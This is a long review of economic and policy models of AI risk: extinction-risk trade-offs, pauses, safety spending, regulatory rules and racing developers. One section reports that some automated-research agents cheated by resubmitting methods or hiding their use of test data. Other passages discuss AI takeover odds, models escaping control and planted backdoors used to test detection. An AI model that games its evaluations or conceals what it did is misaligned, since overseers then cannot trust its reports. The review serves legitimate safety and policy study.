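Suppose AI does make growth as fast as the optimists expect. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that a journal published in 2024, asks how much extinction risk this would justify. In his first model, a planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption by g = 10 percent a year. Each year also carries a hazard, δ, of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors then keep the same consumption for ever. The planner maximises

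e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

which is the chance of survival times the utility of the consumption that survivors enjoy. Jones uses the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1.

Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū, however much people consume. Jones applies this function to consumption, whereas Bostrom applied a similar one to the length of life.

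The planner should keep running the AI as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Starting the AI is therefore worthwhile only if the yearly hazard is below 10/6 percent, or about 1.7 percent. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth, so at some point the planner stops the AI.

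At a hazard of 1 percent a year, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption:

| Curvature γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The results differ so much because v(c) rises faster with consumption when γ is higher. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, and consumption has to grow 55-fold for v(c) to reach 10. If γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, and an increase of 57 percent is enough. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the planner never starts the AI in any of the three cases. Jones made up both hazards for illustration.

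Poorer people should accept more risk for growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8 percent. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If wages collapsed, poor people would have the least reason to take the risk.

### Why longer life justifies more

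Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction, after which AI raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In an extreme case, consumption becomes infinite immediately. The planner compares each case with never using the AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

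| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth, but longer life justifies several times as much. Each extra dollar adds less utility as a person gets richer, whereas an extra year of life adds a full year of utility, and years of life are what extinction would take away.

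Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and people die at 1 percent a year, so a steady good life counts as 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. For that gain alone, a planner could accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent, even if consumption did not rise.

When the planner hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case rises above 90 percent if AI lengthens lives, but falls to about 3 percent or less if it doesn't. The higher figure seems to contradict the argument that future generations are a reason for caution. But Jones's planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever, so refusing it means that nobody ever gets the longer lives. The argument for caution assumes that they can come later.

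The acceptable risk falls if people would come to live longer even without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 50 years, the 25 percent in the short calculation drops to about 16 percent, or to about 8 percent if medicine would do it in 20 years. Houlden's extension of the model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds pauses and growth without AI, which also weakens the case for accepting high risks. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

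### Waiting a year instead of for ever

The practical question in 2026 is whether to delay, and a much smaller risk would justify delaying AI than would justify never building it. In Jones's second model, with 10 percent growth, half the deaths and a 10 percent probability of catastrophe, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by about half a percentage point when γ is 2, or about one point when γ is 1. The highest acceptable risks in the same two cases are much further apart, at 29 percent and almost 60 percent.

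Half a percentage point is roughly what one would expect, because halving an annual death rate of 1 percent saves 0.5 percent of the population each year. Someone who believes AI would save more people than this, or save them immediately, should demand more safety in return for a delay, while someone who expects cures to be slow for other reasons should demand less.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI, because machines have to take over most of the links before growth speeds up, but that they may bring some risks forward. Breaking one link is enough to make a chain fail, so an AI that was superhuman only at programming could help somebody attack the financial system or a virology laboratory years before any AI could run a hospital. If so, the first years of advanced AI carry much of the danger and little of the benefit, and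 a delay at that stage would sacrifice less of the benefit than the long-run growth figures suggest.

### Paying for safety

Delay is one way to reduce the risk from AI, and spending money is another. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up almost 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

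In the model's main example, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The example gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of output. In a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

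These amounts appear too high given Jones's own figure for the value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The likely cause is that the March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year blocks, so life counts ten times too much. With consistent units, 15.8 percent of output would be the right amount to spend for an extinction risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. In the main example, where the risk is 1 percent, the best amount would be zero.

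That weakens Jones's claim that small risks justify large budgets, but many people think the risk is not small. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If those estimates are right, and so are Jones's assumptions about what safety spending can achieve, there is still a case for spending a large share of output on safety.

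### Adopting slowly while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about the dangers over time, whereas Jones's planner knows the risk from the start. In this model, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Slow adoption is most valuable when the harm is irreversible, because a society that discovers the danger after adopting the technology widely cannot undo the damage.

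*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. For example, suppose a year of wide use would bring a benefit of 10, with a 10 percent chance of irreversible harm of 200. Spending that year on small trials that would reveal the danger would forgo the benefit of 10 but avoid an expected harm of 20. If the technology were twice as productive and twice as harmful, the trials would forgo 20 and avoid 40, so the net gain from caution would double from 10 to 20.

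In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they do not account for all the damage to others. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but is usually not enough, which makes sense if AI is more dangerous in some uses than in others. For example, restricting AI in virology laboratories would take away little of its benefit to accountants.

Slow adoption is useful only if a society learns something in the meantime. Some harms, such as gradual damage to people's skills, may become visible only when millions of people use a system. In those cases, earlier adoption can be better, provided that people can reverse it. Nobody could learn from human extinction after it happened, so evidence about that risk has to come from tests, weaker systems and accidents that people survive.

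### Observations that would narrow the range

Software is a good test of whether bottlenecks last. If they are temporary, releases and downloads should start to catch up with coding activity as AI takes over testing and design. If releases and downloads stay nearly flat for several more years while coding activity multiplies, Jones and Tonetti's slow path will look more likely. The spread of robots is the equivalent test for physical work, which GATE largely leaves out. National statistics will be informative later. Even GATE's cautious version gives growth of 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, so ordinary growth at that level of automation would count heavily against GATE.

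In medicine, the most useful figures would be the share of AI-designed drugs that pass their final trials and the time from discovery to widespread use. A reliable early test for the effects of ageing treatments would make delaying AGI more harmful, because it would remove a limit that might hold up cures even if AGI arrived sooner.

Researchers could also learn more about curvature (γ), which matters so much in Jones's first model, by studying how much more people will pay for safer cars, or give up in wages for safer jobs, as they get richer. Doubling an American's consumption raises the value of a year of life from about $250,000 to about $535,000 if γ is 1, and to about $1 million if γ is 2. Such studies could help show which is closer. But they include few people who are many times richer than the average American, so researchers can't learn much from them about how people would value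 life after a 55-fold increase in consumption.

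## What additional time would buy in safety

The safety benefit of a month's delay depends on how much safety research reduces risk in that month, which nobody has measured. If the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a month of delay lowers the probability by about 0.2 percentage points. If research removes 8 percent each month, the reduction is 1.6 points. Serious proposals are based on rates that differ this widely.

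Faster safety research does not always justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model with a 50 percent starting risk, the best wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when research removes about 8 percent of the remaining risk each year. If research is faster, the best wait is shorter because the work is done sooner. If research removes less than about 2.3 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once.

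That minimum rate is much lower for someone who only wants humanity to survive. If the background extinction hazard is 0.1 percent a year, as assumed earlier, waiting improves the odds of survival as long as research removes more than about 0.1 percent of the risk a year.

### Time now or time later

Bostrom favours a late pause because, at his assumed rates, a month of research just after AGI is built would remove almost 10 percent of the remaining risk, compared with less than 1 percent for a month before.

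In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, a group of forecasters also wants most of the extra time to come late. They argue that haste is most dangerous when AI is close to surpassing human experts, and that by then AI systems will be able to help with alignment. They are confident that a strong slowdown should begin around the "Automated Coder", the milestone at which companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether a strong slowdown today would do much good, but all of them want to try a moderate one immediately.

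Waiting for the milestone also has risks, because the government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one. An early trial would give regulators practice. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a developer that moves fast might be building systems that China will steal.

The case for extra time now depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. If they do, early research makes every later model safer; otherwise, much of it is wasted.

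### What automated researchers can do

Safety research could achieve far more in a month if AI did it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

The study covered ten common failures, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, using one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests and disqualified methods that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

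The score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect result on two tests but made no improvement on the third would score zero.

For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been told about. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

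Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On the four where a human idea achieved anything, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

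Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly luck. Some agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score or by hiding their use of test data. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 percent of runs in which they detected this. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also checked their code, so it may have missed tricks that the agents had overlooked in their own work.

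### Research that is hard to check

The agents succeeded on failures that already had good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important safety work has no such tests. Somebody has to judge whether good results on today's models mean that a far more capable system will be safe, and people are often wrong about this. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to notice. This could happen even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

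Combining evidence from different tests is also difficult. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they share the same blind spot. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so research by thousands of them may provide much less independent evidence than it appears to.

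Scientists usually correct such errors with later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Developers who wrongly concluded that a superintelligence was safe might not get a chance to correct the error. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want researchers to find ways of training agents to do this kind of work reliably, but report little progress so far.

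The two papers are compatible, since Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason. Together they suggest that progress could be fast at first and then slow sharply. Suppose a system has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, half of it from failures that tests can detect. If agents eliminate that half in three months, the risk drops to about 10 percent, and a developer who looked only at the test results might think the work was finished. If the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year, it will take more than six years to halve.

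### Four ways to slow a developer

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for the American government, starting with the easiest to introduce. It recommends choosing only one of the two in the middle.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
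| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must recognise AI research |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk while companies press them for a low figure |

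Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because they would be paying for work and then sharing the results with their rivals. But companies might keep their newest methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant.

The nine-month rule is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period, so it too would slow development most if AI greatly accelerated research. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

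The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if assessors are competent, because it rewards any measure that makes AI safer, including withdrawing a misaligned model. The project illustrates the benefit with an 18-month period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. In this illustration, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed. With the cap, it falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

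These figures are judgments offered "for the sake of example", and no experiment supports them. The proposal gives no comparable figures for the other three options. The example also shows a weakness of monthly limits, which is that total risk still grows with time. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month create a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, and about 60 percent if the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months.

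### What a regulator could promise

A regulator would have to choose a rule without knowing how productive safety research will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether the regulator could still promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development. In the main scenario, the deadline is met if no capability milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Twelve months is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

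In the model, a developer divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating the current model, v is how fast capability rises, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

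Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder milestone reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. This requires research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard every month. The rate is derived from the AI Futures Project's guess, so it is not independent evidence for that guess. It is also more optimistic than Bostrom's assumptions, because it amounts to 64 percent a year throughout the period, whereas Bostrom expects progress that fast only in the first few months after AGI exists.

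Even at this rate, keeping both promises is hard. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, and bringing it down to the ceiling would take 5.8 halvings. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months of the 30 before the deadline. If research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 34 months, and keeping both promises would be impossible under any rule.

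Gan finds a plan that works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. If research is exactly 69 percent as productive as he assumes, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

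The drawback is that customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of only 13 percent of the value of services over five years, because most of that value comes near the end. The model leaves out the possibility that a company with Anthropic's fixed costs might fail after that long without revenue.

### Which rules work when research is weak

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's four options with two variants. One is a pause in which the computing power taken from capability research goes to safety research. The other takes computing power for safety from customers, leaves capability research alone, and causes no delay. He adjusts the other five options so that each delays development by at most 12 months. The table shows how many percentage points each option takes off a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, with negative numbers for options that increase the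 risk.

| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Productivity triples as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with more safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| More safety research at customers' expense | 29.1 | 7.4 | 35.9 |
| Pause, with everything going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |
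| Only older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |

The two rules at the top move computing power into safety research early. The two at the bottom slow development mostly near the end, when the current model is already dangerous and every extra month adds exposure. Gan repeats the comparison under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The minimum shares reduce risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, while the cap's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction.

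This ranking contradicts the AI Futures Project's preference for the cap, unless safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. But it partly results from how Gan simulates the cap. His simulated developer slows down only on reaching the limit, whereas one that spent a year on safety research first could stay below the same limit with far less total risk. If safety research achieves nothing, even the minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points, because slower development would only prolong the danger.

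Gan's results on timing also favour early research. A 12-month pause with extra safety research works best if it starts at the Automated Coder, where it reduces the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. That remains true if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by then, the best pause starts in the tenth month, but this only lowers the remaining risk from 30 percent to 27 percent.

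These results do not refute Bostrom's case for a late pause. He assumes that research becomes more than ten times as fast once AGI exists, while Gan tests only a tripling. Even Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already replace human programmers, so the results do not support pausing when models are much weaker.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He does not estimate how likely they are, and there are better counterarguments to some than to others.

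One danger of a pause is the sudden jump in capabilities when it ends and developers can use the chips and algorithms that accumulated in the meantime. The AI Futures Project compares the unused chips to "dry tinder". In Gan's model, catching up quickly is not a problem, because each advance is equally dangerous at any speed and a faster developer spends less time at each dangerous level. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if safety research achieves nothing. But a fast advance may well be more dangerous than a slow one, since people have less time to notice problems. It would be better to limit how much of the new computing power can go to capability research after the pause. Regulators would have to keep enforcing that limit, and it would not stop better algorithms from getting more out of the same chips.

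Development could also move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects if the rule exempted national security. Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause only until a competitor catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at only four to eight months, but expects China to take about a year to catch up after an American halt because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Neither reply deals with military projects. A rule would have to cover them too, which governments would probably resist.

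A pause also prolongs exposure to systems already in use. Near the end of Gan's 18-month full-speed scenario, one more month at the same hazard level would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research stays at its usual level, pausing is no longer worthwhile after about month 16. Developers could respond by pausing earlier, or by withdrawing the dangerous system and going back to an older one, though Gan's model does not include withdrawal. Withdrawal would work only if nobody had stolen the system and it had not already escaped control.

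A pause could also slow safety work. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Badly written rules could fill researchers' time with paperwork, and companies that feel threatened might become defensive and give their safety staff less money and influence. Governments can reduce these risks by tying a slowdown to specific research. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a trial in which 5 to 20 percent of computing power goes to safety. Bostrom accepts that calls for a pause might even increase safety funding, because companies and governments may prefer paying for safety work to stopping.

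Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they may always prefer to wait a few more years. An expiry date would prevent this, but development might then resume before it was safe. A rule could instead specify in advance which test results would end the pause, but this would work only if people trusted the tests.

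### Measuring what a month is worth

Researchers could measure part of the safety value of an extra month by repeating the automated-research experiment at regular intervals. They would keep the target model and computing budget fixed, and record how much each additional month of work reduced failures on tests the agents had never seen. If most of the improvement came in the first week, a long pause would do little more to reduce that kind of failure.

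They could also check how well safety knowledge lasts by applying the same training method to each new generation of models. If a method removed 80 percent of deceptive answers from one model but only 40 percent from its successor, it would have lost half its benefit. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are a start, but those models were not a new generation with new abilities.

Researchers could plant flaws to test the research that is harder to check. A developer could secretly train a model to behave dangerously in rare situations, then give some teams one month to find the problem and others three. The difference in their success would show how much the extra two months helped. Researchers could plant errors in AI-written safety studies in the same way and count how many the reviewers caught.

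None of these experiments directly measures the probability of catastrophe, so somebody would still have to judge how the results relate to it. But in Gan's model, a regulator needs only confidence that safety research has at least a certain level of productivity, not an exact figure. Raising that guaranteed minimum from 69 to 100 percent of his assumed rate would cut the loss to customers over five years from 13 percent to about 4 percent.

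## Models of speed and safety investment

A developer can lose more than it gains by waiting a month for safety research, even when that research would greatly benefit humanity. Since 2013, economists and political scientists have built formal models of how competitors divide their effort between speed and safety. They agree that a larger prize for finishing first makes competitors less careful, but they disagree about whether rivals should know each other's progress and whether greater danger makes them slow down.

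### Skill, precautions and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

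A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a catastrophe, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, so each expects to win with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team's own success replaces a rival's. But the team's AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

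s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. More teams raise the risk because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each of five teams will probably lose. Enmity raises the risk by making victory more valuable. The risk is also higher when μ is small, because the teams' skill levels are then close together and a little carelessness can decide the race.

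### When it helps to know a rival's progress

Teams become less careful when they learn how skilled they are. The following probabilities of catastrophe come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Skill range (μ) | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
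| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own skill cuts corners on safety if that skill is low. An unskilled team wins only if all the others are unskilled too, which becomes unlikely when the range of skill is wide. As a result, adding teams can lower the risk slightly, though it usually raises it. With a skill range of μ = 4 and an enmity of one-half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent.

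If everyone's skill is public, the risk of catastrophe depends on how close the runner-up is to the leader. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile for the runner-up when s is above Δ/e, which limits the leader to that safety level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.25, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent.

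Complete ignorance is the safest case in this model, and it fairly described the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build advanced AI. Developers now know roughly how capable their own models are and can test their rivals' released ones, so the useful comparison is between the cases of private and public knowledge.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a competitor with a score of k₁ beats one with a score of k₂ with probability

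e^(m × k₁)/(e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning, and when m is 6, the same lead gives a 65 percent chance.

When capabilities are public knowledge, competitors that discover they are far apart compete less intensely, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the main numerical example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge reduces the risk.

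Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without proving it, and the United States, fearing it was far behind, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, showed publicly that the United States was narrowly behind, and the United States sped up in that case too. These cases make the mechanism plausible but hardly test it, because the researchers chose them to fit the model and did not measure how much safety anyone gave up.

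Their extension to races in which the loser also runs dangerous tests is closer to AI developers' situation. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is total, safety levels can fall by up to half in the version where no competitor knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each competitor's precautions then reduce only its own share of the risk, so it has less reason to take them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states, a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

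Competitors can also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such an agreement to the 2013 model and finds that, if made early, it can in theory bring full safety and leave every firm better off. In the example with two teams, μ = 1 and a 50 percent risk, the winner would have to promise the loser one-third of the prize. Both teams would then choose full safety, and each would expect half the prize instead of a quarter. The agreement works best before anyone has a clear lead, because a firm that expects to win has little reason to share the prize.

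### Racing for something worth less than nothing

Precautions take time in the 2013 model, but teams do not have budgets. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

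Once the number of competing firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the firm that builds AGI gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, its rivals gain nothing, and every firm loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. With a few firms, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent, so the winner expects 60 − 40 = 20. With more firms, each spends less on safety and the risk rises to 60 percent, so the winner expects 40 − 60 = −20. A firm whose rival wins expects −60, so if somebody else will build AGI anyway, each firm still prefers to build it first.

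Tan's "suicide region" has the same logic, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues connect it to market structure. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they increase the danger on one side of the critical market size and reduce it on the other. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can invest more in both safety and speed. In that case, a cap on computing power could slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous.

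The researchers therefore see a case for having fewer competitors and giving each more support, and for a cautious publicly funded project. They do not have to show that fewer competitors would be good overall, which is a harder question because a merger of leading developers would also raise prices and concentrate power.

Bueno de Mesquita also suggests why executives spending billions on AI ask for regulation. A rule that applies to every firm relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want such a rule for selfish reasons. Asking for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a firm is public-spirited or that it wants to shut out competitors.

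### What a developer demands for a month's delay

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* expresses the choice between speed and safety as a price. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It describes danger in much the same way as his work on risk ceilings.

In one model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. They devote a fixed 5 percent to safety research and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three developers. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a stake worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. A developer that arrives one year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one-third if all three arrive together.

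Gan measures the value of a month as how much one more month of development lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard summed over the whole period. At a value of 8.3 percent, an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which would reduce a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 73 percent. A developer's hurdle is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which it would accept a month's delay.

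Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The only loss comes from receiving the payoff a month later, which lowers its value by 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year. The hurdle is therefore 0.25 percent.

Suppose instead that each developer decides alone, and that a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't affect who wins. The loss from delay is still 0.25 percent. But only a third of the hazard comes from the developer's own systems, so a developer that slows down by itself gets a third of the safety benefit. The full safety benefit of the month therefore has to be three times the loss, or 0.75 percent, before the delay is worthwhile.

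In a contest at equal speeds, the developer's expected payoff is 2B, which is its stake of B plus a third of the 3B prize. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces that payoff by about 0.05B, or 2.5 percent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Since the developer still gets only a third of the safety benefit, its hurdle is three times that loss, or about 8.3 percent.

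For N developers, the general formula is

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (here one-half), and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds (here 0.075 a month).

In Gan's baseline, each month of delay is worth more when developers are moving fast. They slow down only until the value of another month of delay falls to their hurdle, the minimum value they require to accept it, so developers with a lower hurdle move more slowly.

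| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
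| Common rule, at most a year's delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule amounts to a near halt. With a research share of 0.06 percent, developers still finish in 69 months only because their computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold by then. A government is unlikely to enforce such a rule for almost six years. The version with a one-year limit is more realistic, but its 47 percent probability of catastrophe is far from safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* found a much lower probability with a pause of the same length by moving computing power into safety research, which this model does not allow.

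Gan's common rule is also the best rule for the three developers together. It does not account for the benefits to customers or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it is not necessarily best for the public.

### Safer research, faster racing

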